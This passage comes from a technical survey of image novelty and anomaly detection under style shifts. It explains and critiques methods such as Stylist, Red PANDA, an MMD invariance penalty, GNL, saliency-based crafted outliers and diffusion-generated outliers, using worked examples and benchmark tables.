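False alarms are dangerous on the road too, because a car that brakes suddenly for a shadow may be hit from behind. A detector that examines ten images a second and raises a false alarm in one image out of a thousand raises 36 false alarms an hour. A car can reduce this number by waiting until several images in a row show the same object, but the delay leaves less time to stop. Waiting also doesn't remove the false alarms that fog or darkness can cause in image after image.

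The two settings also differ in how easily someone can correct the threshold. A hospital that installs a new scanner can collect healthy scans for a few weeks and have doctors read every image in the meantime. Raising the threshold would then reduce false alarms, although it wouldn't restore the detector's ability to rank diseased scans above healthy ones. A car may pass from sunshine into a dark tunnel and out into rain within a minute, so a threshold chosen for one condition may soon be wrong.

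## Using known environments to find and discard style features

A hospital group that trains a detector on healthy scans usually knows which hospital each scan came from, so it can treat each hospital as an environment and use its name as the label. If a feature's values differ between two hospitals that scanned similar healthy people, the difference probably comes from the scanners or the software, and the detector can ignore that feature. The developer can find such features without examples of disease or descriptions of what the images show.

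### Stylist

Smeu and colleagues use environment labels to delete features from a pretrained network. Their method, Stylist, gives each feature a score for how much it changes between environments. For feature i, it makes a histogram f_i(a) of the feature's values in each environment a. It then measures the Wasserstein distance W between the histograms for each pair of environments and averages the results:

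score_i = average of W(f_i(a), f_i(b)) over all pairs of environments a and b

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one histogram into the other. If the environments contain the same number of images, one can compute it by sorting both sets of values and averaging the differences between values of the same rank. Stylist removes the features with the highest scores, and an ordinary detector uses the rest.

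Suppose the fruit detector has three features, and its training set contains an apple, a pear and a banana in each of three styles. The table lists the values in that order.

| Feature | Photographs | Paintings | Clip art | Stylist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elongation | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 |
| Corners | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Fine texture | 9, 9, 8 | 7, 7, 6 | 5, 5, 4 | 2.67 |

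For fine texture, the distance is 2 between photographs and paintings, 2 between paintings and clip art, and 4 between photographs and clip art. The average is 2.67, so Stylist removes this feature first.

A sketched banana has an elongation of 5, one corner and no fine texture. When the detector uses all three features, the nearest training image is the clip-art banana, at a distance of 4. A photographed laptop has an elongation of 2, three corners and a texture value of 9, which puts it at a distance of 3 from the photographed pear. The detector therefore ranks the banana as more novel than the laptop. Without the texture feature, the banana's distance falls to 0 and the laptop's stays at 3.

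The Wasserstein distance is in the feature's own units, so a feature with a wide range can get a high score from a modest relative change. Smeu and colleagues also tried the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, which doesn't depend on units. It did slightly better on satellite images and slightly worse on their synthetic dataset.

### How much deleting features helps

Smeu and colleagues tested Stylist on three datasets, each with styles that were absent from training:

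- fMoW contains satellite images of sites such as airports and hospitals. The training images come from Europe, America, Asia and Africa, and the test images from Australia.
- DomainNet contains objects in several kinds of picture. Training uses photographs, paintings, clip art and infographics, and testing uses sketches and quick line drawings.
- COCOShift, the synthetic dataset, has food as its normal content and electronics and kitchenware as its novelties. Training uses five kinds of landscape as backgrounds, and testing uses four others.

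The table shows AUROC before and after Stylist removed features. COCOShift95 is the version in which normal objects are most strongly linked to particular landscapes. The local outlier factor compares the density of training data around an image with the density around its neighbours. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around the training data.

| Features and detector | fMoW | DomainNet | COCOShift95 |
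|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, nearest neighbours | 59.0 → 60.3% | 50.6 → 50.8% | 79.8 → 85.1% |
| ResNet-18, nearest neighbours, vectors scaled to length one | 41.9 → 49.9% | 52.5 → 52.8% | 86.2 → 86.2% |
| ResNet-18, local outlier factor | 58.0 → 60.8% | 51.1 → 52.0% | 83.4 → 86.5% |
| ResNet-18, one-class SVM | 46.9 → 54.3% | 50.4 → 51.4% | 52.6 → 58.4% |
| CLIP, nearest neighbours | 54.3 → 55.5% | 60.8 → 61.5% | 94.5 → 94.9% |
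| BLIP-2, nearest neighbours | 58.6 → 59.1% | 65.1 → 65.8% | 96.7 → 96.8% |

Stylist's largest gain, 8 points on fMoW, only raises a detector from below chance to chance. On COCOShift95, scaling the feature vectors to length one raises the nearest-neighbour result from 79.8% to 86.2%, which is higher than Stylist achieves without scaling. Stylist adds nothing after scaling. With CLIP and BLIP-2, two networks trained on images and text, its gains are 0.1 to 1.3 points. Switching from ResNet-18 to either network helps far more than Stylist on DomainNet and COCOShift95, but not on fMoW.

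CLIP had an advantage on COCOShift because Smeu and colleagues kept only the composite pictures in which CLIP could identify the object. This may explain part of its 94.5% score. BLIP-2 scored even higher, although it was not used to select the pictures.

The table also shows the best result over different fractions of features kept. One option is to keep all the features, so the score with Stylist can never be lower than the score without it. The best fraction ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the detector and dataset, so there is no obvious default. For nearest neighbours on COCOShift95 it was 30%, chosen by performance on the test images.

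Smeu and colleagues checked how much this choice mattered on COCOShift. When they chose the fraction using validation images in the training styles, they kept 25% of the features and got 85.0%, almost the same result. But computing an AUROC on validation images requires labelled novelties, which someone developing a novelty detector normally doesn't have. They also don't describe what their validation set contains. They don't report this comparison for fMoW or DomainNet, where a gain of 0.2 points could easily come from choosing the best of many fractions.

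The advantage of environment labels also depends on how unevenly the training data cover the environments. The next table compares Stylist with other ways of ranking features, again using ResNet-18, nearest neighbours and the best fraction. "PCA loadings" ranks features by their contribution to the main directions in which the training images vary, and "dispersion" ranks them by the ratio of two kinds of average. Neither uses environment labels. Mutual information measures how well a feature predicts the label.

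| Ranking | Uses labels | Balanced | 75% link | 95% link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features kept | no | 80.9% | 80.4% | 79.8% |
| Stylist | yes | 83.5% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| PCA loadings | no | 84.6% | 84.7% | 83.7% |
| Dispersion | no | 84.1% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
| Mutual information | yes | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.9% |

PCA loadings beat Stylist by 1.1 points on the balanced data, tied at 75% and lost by 1.4 points at 95%. Smeu and colleagues created the stronger links by removing images from three of the five training landscapes until each had about 70, while the other two kept about 1,400. The 95% version has less than half the training images of the balanced one, which could also affect the comparison.

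Stylist seems to find style features. In one test, the researchers extracted features separately from each object and its background and joined the two lists. The 40% of features that Stylist ranked highest all came from the backgrounds. With ordinary features from whole images, the top 5% identified the type of landscape almost as well as the full set did. But a feature that predicts the landscape may also carry information about the object, and Stylist can only keep or delete the whole feature.

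### Red PANDA

Retraining the network could separate style from content when a single feature contains both. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red PANDA*, take normal images labelled with a nuisance attribute, such as camera angle, and train an encoder whose output should carry no information about it. The encoder f starts as a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The main part of its training loss is

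L_con = log Σ exp(sim(f(x_i), f(x_j)))

The sum covers only pairs of images with the same nuisance label, and sim measures the similarity of their feature vectors. Minimising the loss pushes photographs away from one another and sketches away from one another, but never photographs away from sketches. Each group therefore tends to spread evenly over the space of possible vectors. If both groups cover the space in the same way, a vector's position no longer shows which group it came from.

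Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is necessary but not sufficient, because the two groups could cover the same space while photographed bananas landed on top of sketched apples. In practice, they find that matching content often lines up.

Two further loss terms preserve content. One keeps the vectors of slightly altered copies of an image close together. The other trains a generator G to rebuild each image x from f(x) and its nuisance label n by penalising the difference between x and G(f(x), n). Since the generator receives the label directly, the encoder only needs to store everything else. At test time, the detector compares an image's vector with the nearest training vector.

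Cohen and colleagues designed their tests to show whether a detector flags familiar content because of its style. They left some combinations of content and style out of training, such as one car model seen from one angle. These combinations are still normal, so a good detector should score them like other normal images and below true novelties. The tests used Cars3D (car models seen from different angles), SmallNORB (toys photographed from different angles), and Edges2Shoes (photographs and outline drawings of shoes).

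In the table, "novelty" is the AUROC for separating true novelties from the removed combinations (ideally 100%), and "false alarm" is the AUROC for separating the removed combinations from familiar ones (ideally 50%). The "one loss for all images" version uses the same kind of contrastive training without grouping images by label. MeanShifted is an existing detector that doesn't use the labels.

| Test | One loss for all images | MeanShifted | Red PANDA |
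|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, novelty | 74.1% | 91.7% | 98.0% |
| Cars3D, false alarm | 51.9% | 59.5% | 50.6% |
| SmallNORB, novelty | 63.8% | 81.1% | 94.3% |
| SmallNORB, false alarm | 72.8% | 87.0% | 58.1% |
| Edges2Shoes, novelty | 51.0% | 38.6% | 71.9% |
| Edges2Shoes, false alarm | 64.2% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Grouping by label improved the novelty result by 21 to 31 points over the version with a single loss, which is good evidence that the labels help. An ordinary test of separating novelties from all normal images would have missed much of this benefit. On SmallNORB, Red PANDA's AUROC on that test was only slightly higher than MeanShifted's (95.3% versus 94.8%), because the removed combinations made up only part of the normal test set.

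These tests mix familiar and unfamiliar combinations of content and style, so they can reveal ranking errors that a test in a single style would miss. But every camera angle and kind of picture appeared somewhere in training. The results therefore show that Red PANDA can handle a new combination of known content and style, but not whether it can handle a new style.

### A penalty for differences between environments

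Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, add a penalty to the training of existing detectors. Let Z be the feature vector that a detector computes for an image. They prove that if Z depends only on core features, it must be statistically independent of the environment. If a common cause links the environment to whether an image is normal, the independence must hold among normal images and among anomalies separately. Since the training set contains only normal images, they can enforce the condition only there:

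Ω = Σ MMD(distribution of Z in environment a, distribution of Z in environment b)

The sum runs over all pairs of different environments. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of vectors are. Its square is the average similarity of vectors within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. A common measure of similarity for vectors at distance d is exp(−d²/2), which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. If every image from one hospital had a value of 0 and every image from another had 2, the squared MMD would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73. The MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same.

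MMD can detect differences that Stylist misses. Suppose two features are always equal at one hospital and always opposite at another. Each feature alone could have the same histogram at both hospitals, so Stylist would keep both. But the pairs of values would differ, so MMD would be positive.

Training minimises the detector's usual loss plus a penalty λΩ, where λ sets the penalty's strength. If λ is too large, the network can reduce the penalty by discarding content. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with points (x₁, x₂, x₃), where x₃ records the environment and a point is normal when x₁ = x₂. An encoder that outputs only x₁ ignores the environment, but it gives the normal point (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) the same output. The best λ on tissue images ranged from 1 to 100 depending on the detector, and it would be hard to choose without labelled anomalies.

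They tested six detectors on Camelyon17, which contains lymph node tissue from five hospitals. They trained on healthy tissue from two hospitals and tested on the other three. They also used Waterbirds, treating one kind of bird as normal. Its training set had 3,498 images of birds on land and 184 of birds on water, and the shifted test showed both kinds of bird on water. The table gives AUROC without and with the penalty, averaged over the three new hospitals for Camelyon17.

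| Detector | Camelyon17, new hospitals | Waterbirds, on water |
|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 77.1 → 79.5% | 63.0 → 69.8% |
| Reverse distillation | 74.5 → 77.3% | 61.7 → 72.3% |
| MeanShifted | 71.2 → 77.3% | 62.9 → 72.6% |
| Red PANDA | 65.4 → 73.8% | 69.1 → 72.1% |
| CFA | 53.7 → 55.5% | 70.5 → 75.9% |
| CSI | 53.5 → 60.1% | 62.6 → 67.4% |

The penalty improved every detector on both datasets, by an average of about 5 points on tissue and 7 on birds. Results on birds in the more common setting, on land, also improved for all six detectors. On Fashion-MNIST, where the researchers altered hue, texture, lightness and position, the penalty added 2 to 6 points when all four had changed, but it lowered the scores of three of the five detectors by 1 to 2 points in the original style.

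Without the penalty, Red PANDA scored 65.4% at the new hospitals, below STFPM and reverse distillation, two teacher-student detectors that don't use hospital labels. This is a reason to be cautious about its results on curated images. Cohen and colleagues themselves expect this type of training to work less well on images collected in the wild.

The experimental set-up may matter as much as the penalty. Reverse distillation, trained on three hospitals without the penalty, scored about 71% at the remaining two. Mirzaei and colleagues reported 56.3% for the same detector, probably on the same collection with a similar split. This difference is larger than any gain in the table.

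Like the tests of Stylist, these tests evaluate each new style separately, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen at the old hospitals would still work.

### Using environments during pretraining

A developer can also use environment labels before training the detector. In *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection*, Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) pretrained networks on wildlife camera photographs, treating each camera location as an environment. They then applied eight simple anomaly detectors to the networks' features. Contrastive training normally teaches a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar features. Their method, EA-MoCo, also pairs an image with the most similar one from another location, so that the network learns to ignore the location.

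The average AUROC rose from 63.0% with ordinary classifier training to 71.7% with EA-MoCo. Contrastive training without environment labels reached 70.4%, so most of this gain doesn't come from the labels. For the nearest-neighbour detector, adding the labels lowered the result from 78.9% to 77.0%.

Among networks trained as classifiers, LISA, which does use the environments, had a clearer advantage, with an average of 71.1%. But it also needs class labels for the normal images, and it lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 75.7% to 66.9%. When Carvalho and colleagues tried this kind of classifier pretraining on altered images of digits and clothing, performance fell sharply compared with their unmodified detectors.

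### When the assumptions fail

All these methods need environment labels for normal images in at least two styles. These labels are often easy to get. Hospitals record where they took each scan, and Cohen and colleagues found that CLIP could label shoe images as photographs or drawings with 99.97% accuracy. But a factory with one camera and one lamp has only one environment, so it would need a method that creates its own variation, such as training on synthetic styles.

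A more serious problem arises when the content also differs between environments. Suppose the fruit detector's photographs all show bananas, its paintings all show apples, and its clip art all shows pears. With the values from the earlier table, elongation is 5 in the photographs, 1 in the paintings and 3 in the clip art, so the Stylist score for elongation is (4 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2.67. Fine texture is 8, 7 and 5, which gives a score of 2. Stylist therefore removes elongation, a core feature, before texture.

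The detector then makes both kinds of error. A photographed pencil that matches the banana in corners and texture but has an elongation of 9 would have scored 4 with all the features. Without the elongation feature, it scores 0 and passes as normal. The sketched banana still differs from every training image in texture, so it scores 5.1 and is wrongly flagged as novel.

The penalty of Carvalho and colleagues can cause the same loss less visibly. They point out that patients also differ between hospitals, including in their ages and other illnesses. If one hospital scans mostly young people and another mostly old people, the features can have the same distribution at both only if the network removes the effects of age. Brains shrink both with age and in dementia, so removing these effects could make the network miss a sign of disease.

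Smeu and colleagues tested the effect of unequal content by resampling their datasets so that every environment had the same mix of classes. AUROC stayed the same or rose by up to 0.87 points. This is only weak reassurance, because the mix had varied little to begin with and the correction needs class labels. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to perform significantly worse when environments share little content. Their weakest results came from Edges2Shoes, where the training photographs included no sandals and the drawings no boots. The difference in appearance may also have contributed, since photographs and drawings look less alike than images from two camera angles do.

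The methods also rely on a new style differing from the old ones in ways that the old ones differed from each other. Suppose the fruit detector has a fourth feature, the tint of the background, which is 0 in all the training images. Its Stylist score is 0, which ranks it among the safest features to keep. A banana sketched on brown paper with a tint of 4 is at a distance of 4 from every training banana, even after Stylist has removed texture. The laptop's score is still 3, so the ranking is wrong again. Carvalho and colleagues' penalty has the same problem, because a feature that is constant in training adds nothing to the difference between environments.

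The experiments fit this explanation without proving it. Stylist helped the nearest-neighbour detector most on COCOShift, where the old and new backgrounds were all outdoor scenes, and hardly at all on DomainNet, where the new images were line drawings. But ResNet-18 was close to chance on DomainNet whichever features were selected, so it may not have recognised the objects in the drawings.

The evidence that adding environments helps is also mixed, even though more environments should cover more kinds of variation. When Carvalho and colleagues trained with the penalty on three hospitals instead of two, AUROC at the last two hospitals rose for three detectors and fell for the other three.

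A developer can partly test this assumption without anomalous images by leaving one known environment out of training and counting how many of its normal images the detector flags. If a detector trained on three hospitals flags half of the healthy scans from a fourth, the first three probably didn't vary in the ways that matter. A low rate is less conclusive, since a detector that has discarded its core features would also flag few images.

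## Training with synthetic styles and crafted outliers

Developers with data from only one environment can create the missing variation by altering normal images. Some methods change only the style and keep the normal label, while others also damage the object to make outliers.

### Learning from altered normal images

*Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) presents generalized normality learning (GNL), which some later papers call ADShift. The method uses only normal images and extends Deng and Li's teacher-student detector, in which the student rebuilds the teacher's features from a compressed code.

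For each training image x, GNL makes altered copies x'₁ to x'_N with AugMix, a standard procedure that blends several randomly altered versions of an image. Cao and colleagues removed the operations that shear or shift the image, because these could turn a normal part into a defective one. They then train the student with three losses:

L = 0.9 L_ori + 0.05 L_abs + 0.05 L_lowf

L_ori is Deng and Li's original loss. L_abs is the average difference between the compressed code of x and the codes of its copies. L_lowf is the same average for the last features that the student rebuilds, which describe edges and other fine detail. Both differences depend on cosine similarity. If the difference is one minus the similarity, and the codes of two copies have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to the code of x, L_abs is 0.2. *Filter or Compensate* (2024) describes L_abs and L_lowf as consistency losses that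 filter out information specific to one distribution.

At test time, GNL also pulls the style of each new image towards the training style. It picks a normal training image at random and compares the two images' features in the first two blocks of the teacher network. It sorts both sets of values and replaces each value of the new image with a mixture:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × training value of the same rank

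Suppose the new image has the values 10, 17 and 12, the training image has 1, 2 and 6, and α is 0.5. The values become 5.5, 11.5 and 7. Their order is unchanged, so the picture mostly keeps its layout, but they are now closer to the training values. This step would also shrink an extreme value caused by a defect.

The table compares the AUROC of Deng and Li's detector with that of GNL. The last four rows are results on PACS, which contains seven kinds of object in four styles, with one kind at a time used as the normal class.

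| Test images | Deng and Li | GNL |
|---|---|---|
| Factory images, original | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Factory images, changed contrast | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| Factory images, added noise | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Factory images, blurred | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten digits, original | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| Handwritten digits, coloured patches added | 58.1% | 70.9% |
| Objects, photographs (training style) | 81.5% | 87.7% |
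| Objects, art | 61.1% | 65.6% |
| Objects, cartoons | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| Objects, sketches | 55.1% | 62.4% |

GNL usually helps when the style changes, most of all on the coloured digits. Under stronger changes of contrast, it kept an AUROC of about 90% on the factory images, while three competitors fell by 30 to 35 points. But it did not improve results on blurred images, and an older detector, f-AnoGAN, did slightly better on sketches, with 63.8%.

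The training losses and the test-time step each improve detection. Averaged over art, cartoons and sketches, AUROC was 58.8% for Deng and Li's detector, 61.7% with the new losses, 61.1% with the test-time step and 65.3% with both. Adding AugMix images to the detector's training without the consistency losses gave only 59.1%.

### Why invariance is not enough

Altered copies only provide information about the properties they change. If the copies change the colours of a banana photograph, GNL learns to give a green banana and a yellow one similar features. The table in the photograph and the shape of the banana stay the same in every copy, so nothing in the training data indicates that the table may vary but the shape may not.

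The consistency losses can't determine whether the student preserves the banana or the table, because a network that gave every image the same code would satisfy L_abs perfectly. L_ori prevents that solution by requiring the student to reconstruct the teacher's features. But those features describe the table as well as the banana, so L_ori rewards preserving both equally.

Training for invariance can also make a detector ignore a core feature if the developer chooses the wrong alterations. A detector for rotten bananas has to pick out brown patches, and training it to ignore colour would make that harder.

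The resulting robustness can be narrow. When Mirzaei and colleagues changed the backgrounds of the same factory images, GNL's AUROC fell from 96.5% to 54.0%, and that of Deng and Li's detector, which uses no consistency losses, fell from 98.5% to 56.8%. Across 12 pairs of datasets, GNL averaged 77.9% in the training style and 58.2% after the shift.

### Damaging the object but keeping its style

Mirzaei and colleagues add the missing information by crafting outliers from the normal images. They try to damage the core features of each image without changing its style.

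It begins by locating the object. Grad-CAM, a tool for interpreting image classifiers, produces a saliency map that shows how strongly each region influenced the output of a pretrained network. The method computes one map for the original image and one for a lightly altered copy, for example with different colours, and multiplies them point by point. A region with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. A region that was important only in the original colours, with values of 0.7 and 0.1, gets 0.07. (The light alterations in the paper's pseudocode include horizontal flips, but the pseudocode has no step that flips the second map back. Without that step, the maps would not line up for an object on one side of the image.)

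Next, the method slides a window over the combined map and stops where the total saliency is highest. The window covers a randomly chosen 20% to 50% of the image. Two severe distortions, such as rotation and elastic warping, are then applied to the part inside the window. If m is a mask that is 1 inside the window and 0 outside, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the distortions, the outlier is

x_OOD = τ₁(τ₂(m · x)) + (1 − m) · x

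A photograph of a banana on a table becomes a photograph of a warped, unrecognisable object on the same table in the same light.

Light alterations then vary the colours and sharpness of both images, but the intact banana is still labelled normal and the warped one OOD. A model therefore cannot use the colours or the table to tell the two groups apart. This weakens the link between style and label in the causal graph described earlier.

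Finally, two ResNet-18 networks, a teacher and a student, learn from these images. The teacher has fixed pretrained weights and a new output layer that learns to separate normal images from crafted outliers. The student learns to match the teacher on normal images and differ from it on outliers. The paper is inconsistent about whether the student starts from scratch or from pretrained weights. At test time, the OOD score is the difference between the two networks' outputs.

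Each output combines features from three depths of the network with the result of the new layer. The method averages the features over the whole image, unlike Deng and Li's detector, which uses the largest local difference. Averaging may make small defects harder to detect.

### The contrastive loss

Let x¹ and x² be two lightly altered versions of a normal image, and let x̃¹ be the outlier crafted from x¹. For any two images u and v, define

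s(u, v) = exp(cos(f_s(u), f_t(v)) / γ)

Here f_s(u) is the student's output for u, f_t(v) is the teacher's output for v, and γ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The main term of the student's loss for x¹ is

−log [ (s(x¹, x¹) + s(x¹, x²)) / Σ (s(x¹, v) + s(x̃¹, v)) ]

The sum covers every altered image v in the training batch, both normal and crafted. The loss falls as the student's output for x¹ becomes more similar to the teacher's outputs for x¹ and x², which are in the numerator, and less similar to the teacher's outputs for the other images. It also falls as the student's output for the outlier x̃¹ becomes less similar to all of the teacher's outputs, including the one for x̃¹.

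Suppose the batch contains only two normal versions and two crafted outliers, and γ is 1. The student's output for x¹ has a similarity of 0.9 to the teacher's outputs for both normal versions, and all other similarities are 0. The loss is then 0.80. If the student also copied the teacher on the outliers, with similarities of 0.9 there too, the loss would rise to 1.03. An ordinary teacher-student loss does not penalize this, so the student may learn to copy the teacher on novelties as well.

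The full loss adds the same term for x² and a version with the student and teacher exchanged. A separate classification loss trains the teacher's new output layer.

Mirzaei and colleagues also tried simply rewarding similarity on normal images and penalising it on outliers. After the shift, AUROC was 14 to 22 points lower on six datasets, and training was unstable. Removing only the exchanged version of the contrastive loss lowered AUROC by 2 to 6 points.

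### What the theorem guarantees

A detector trained on crafted outliers may still miss real ones. Mirzaei and colleagues bound this risk by comparing L'_n, the average loss measured on n training examples, with L, the expected loss on normal images and real outliers in equal numbers. With high probability,

|L'_n − L| ≤ training-sample error + ½ A ‖p_crafted − p_real‖

The training-sample error shrinks as n grows and is larger for more flexible detectors. A depends on the size of the loss across all possible inputs. The final factor is the distance between the distributions of core features in crafted and real outliers, calculated as the square root of the integrated squared difference between their probability densities. More training images don't reduce this distance, and calculating it requires real outliers.

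The bound can be too weak to rule out any result. Suppose the only possible contents are intact fruit, warped fruit and laptops. Suppose also that every crafted outlier is a warped fruit, every real outlier is a laptop, and a wrong decision has a loss of 1. The distance is then √2 and A can be as large as √3, so the second term can reach 1.22, which is above the maximum possible average loss of 1.

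Mirzaei and colleagues expect the distance to be small when real outliers are minor alterations of normal samples. That may be reasonable for a bent screw, but less so for a new species of bird. The theorem also covers only core features, so it assumes that style no longer affects the decision and doesn't prove that the training method achieves this.

### Results after a change of style

Mirzaei and colleagues tested their method on the seven medical and driving pairs described earlier and on five pairs with synthetic changes of style:

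- MVTec AD and VisA contain factory products and materials. The researchers recoloured the background behind each object and added a border to images of materials.
- Waterbirds is the earlier test with landbirds as the normal class, in which the background changes from land to water.
- Two DiagViB datasets contain coloured digits or clothing. Texture, size, position, brightness and saturation vary, and the shifted test uses five combinations of conditions that are absent from training.

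The table shows the AUROC of their method before and after each shift, and the best result after the shift among the ten existing detectors.

| Dataset pair | Mirzaei and colleagues | Best existing detector after shift |
|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | 92.9 → 84.2% | Transformaly, 70.5% |
| Lymph node tissue | 75.0 → 72.4% | Red PANDA, 65.9% |
| Brain MRI | 98.2 → 79.0% | UniAD, 74.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 72.8 → 71.6% | Transformaly, 70.3% |
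| White blood cells | 88.8 → 72.1% | UniAD, 60.8% |
| Skin | 90.7 → 70.8% | UniAD, 72.5% |
| Retina | 96.1 → 73.2% | Transformaly, 63.0% |
| MVTec AD | 94.2 → 87.6% | UniAD, 72.8% |
| VisA | 89.3 → 82.1% | UniAD, 70.1% |
| Waterbirds | 76.5 → 74.0% | Transformaly, 79.3% |
| DiagViB digits | 93.1 → 73.8% | Red PANDA, 76.8% |
| DiagViB clothing | 92.1 → 78.7% | CSI, 74.5% |

After the shift, their method averaged 76.6%, compared with 63.9% for UniAD, the best existing detector overall. The method also did best in the training style, averaging 88.3%, which was 5.1 points above GLAD, the best existing detector in that style, at 83.2%. Mirzaei and colleagues report a gain of 6.7 points, but that is the difference from MSAD, which averaged 81.6%.

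Their method still lost 11.7 points on average. UniAD lost only slightly more, 13.2 points, which means much of the 12.7-point lead after the shift existed beforehand. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a detector that starts near chance cannot lose many points.

The swapped datasets give a better measure of robustness. On the five medical collections with results in both directions, training on the same collection used for testing, instead of the other one, raised the AUROC of the paper's method by 10 points on average, compared with 16 points for the three existing detectors. The method therefore seems to reduce the loss in AUROC from a new medical style by more than a third, but most of the loss remains.

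Its lead was smaller when the datasets were swapped. On the six pairs tested both ways, it averaged 75.0% after the original shift and 74.5% after the reverse one. The best of the three existing detectors reached 64.0% and 66.3%.

Other detectors do better in some settings. Red PANDA did best on the digits, but it used environment labels, which the new method doesn't need. Transformaly beat the new method by more than 5 points on Waterbirds, and UniAD also did slightly better there. For factory images in the training style, GLAD had an AUROC of 99.3% on MVTec AD and 99.5% on VisA, well above the new method's. A factory that can keep its lighting and backgrounds constant may therefore be better off with GLAD.

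### How independent were the tests?

The paper is inconsistent about whether 5% of the normal training images were in the shifted style. A separate experiment with 5% shifted images gave 79.8% on street scenes, compared with 84.2% in the main results, and the MVTec AD and VisA results also differed. This suggests that the main results for these three pairs used no shifted images. The Waterbirds training set did include some, since 180 of its 3,600 landbirds were on water. With 20% shifted images, the method reached 89.3% on street scenes and 91.2% on MVTec AD.

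Another concern is that the altered backgrounds in the factory test resemble the training data. Mirzaei and colleagues say they made the MVTec AD test by lightly altering the backgrounds, and their method trains on lightly altered images. This could inflate its score, but it can't explain the whole advantage, because the version without crafted outliers also trained on lightly altered images and scored only 54.3% after the shift.

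Recolouring has an advantage over comparing two hospitals because the object and any defect stay the same. So differences in defect difficulty can't explain why existing detectors did so badly. For materials such as leather, however, the test added a border without changing the material's appearance, so it doesn't measure how detectors perform under new lighting.

### Which parts of the method matter

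Mirzaei and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their method and repeated the tests on five datasets. The table gives the average AUROC after the shift.

| Version | Average after shift |
|---|---|
| No crafted outliers | 59.8% |
| Outliers, but an ordinary teacher-student loss | 70.2% |
| Outliers, but no classification task for the teacher | 72.7% |
| Outliers with distortions in random places | 73.0% |
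| Full method | 79.7% |

Crafted outliers made the largest difference. They raised the average by 13 points even when the distortions were placed at random, and using saliency to choose the location added another 7. Replacing the contrastive loss with the ordinary loss lowered the average by nearly 10 points.

A second experiment, which distorted the entire image, gives weaker evidence that the method must find the object. The reported averages after the shift are 65.9% for whole-image distortion and 76.8% for the full method. But the ten individual results for whole-image distortion average 73.0%, so the real difference is about 4 points rather than 11. Whole-image distortion did slightly better than the full method on Waterbirds and skin images, and nearly as well on lymph node tissue.

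The size of the distorted area mattered little until it became very large. Windows covering 40% to 70% of the image lowered AUROC by 7 to 9 points compared with the usual 20% to 50%. Larger windows include more of the background, so this fits the idea that outliers should keep the original style. The drop could also mean that more heavily distorted outliers are too easy to recognise.

Other ways of making outliers worked less well in the same detector. The best alternative after the shift was CutPaste, which cuts out part of an image and pastes it elsewhere. It averaged 69.1% over seven datasets, compared with 79.9% for the saliency-based outliers. Dream-OOD, which generates whole images from text, averaged 66.0%. Mirzaei and colleagues attribute the difference to style, because the generated images change the background along with the object.

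### Replacing the object with a diffusion model

A warped banana keeps most of its colour and texture. An image generator could instead replace the banana with a recognisable new object and keep the table. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, SONA, uses Stable Diffusion, which makes an image by repeatedly predicting and removing noise.

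SONA adds a random amount of noise to a training image and then removes it under the guidance of two labels. For a photograph of a barn, the labels might be "barn" and "airliner". At each step, the model predicts the noise both with and without a label, and the difference, ψ, shows where that label affects the image. Regions where "barn" has the largest effect count as core, and regions where it has the smallest effect count as style. The guidance is

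Δ = −M_core ψ(barn) + M_style ψ(barn) + M_new ψ(airliner)

Each M is a mask that is 1 in the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. The first term removes the barn, the second preserves its surroundings, and the third draws the airliner. M_new excludes the style region so that the new object doesn't change the whole picture.

Yoon and colleagues then train a classifier to predict the class labels of normal images and to give all classes equal probability on outliers. A further loss reduces the information that an outlier's features share with those of its source image.

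With 200 ImageNet classes as ID, SONA reached an average AUROC of 88.4% on near-OOD images, which show new classes similar to the known ones. Softmax confidence without outliers reached 83.3%, Dream-OOD 80.6%, and training on real outlier photographs 84.8%. These tests measure how well SONA detects new content in ordinary photographs, so they don't show how well it handles a new style.

Keeping the original surroundings seems to account for much of the gain. Guidance that removed the old object and drew the new one gave a near-OOD AUROC of 84.6%, and adding the term that preserves style raised it to 88.4%. This agrees with Mirzaei and colleagues' finding that Dream-OOD makes less useful outliers, although both groups compared Dream-OOD with their own methods.

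SONA would be harder to use for novelty detection than the distortion method. It needs a label for each normal image, a list of objects that count as new, and a generator that can draw them. A general-purpose generator may produce realistic barns and airliners but unrealistic tumours. SONA also uses class labels to train its classifier, so its results may not carry over to an unlabelled set of normal images.

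### Extra and missing parts under changed lighting

A logical anomaly breaks a rule about the number, position or combination of parts, even though each part may be undamaged and familiar. For example, a box of pushpins may have two normal pins in a compartment that should hold one.

Efe and Temizel (2026) create synthetic anomalies in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*. A person describes a correct product, and a language model proposes 20 ways to break the rules in that description, such as adding a second pushpin to a compartment. An image editor then makes one of these changes to each normal photograph. People check the results with the help of another model and discard failed edits. They kept 1,463 of the 1,778 edited training images for the five products in the study.

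Efe and Temizel train a large pretrained network to classify each image as normal or as one of the anomaly types. If a product has several normal versions, such as bottles of cherry, orange and banana juice, an automatic procedure assigns each version its own class. Otherwise the network might classify cherry juice with a banana label as normal, because both parts appear in normal images. The OOD score is one minus the total probability of all normal classes.
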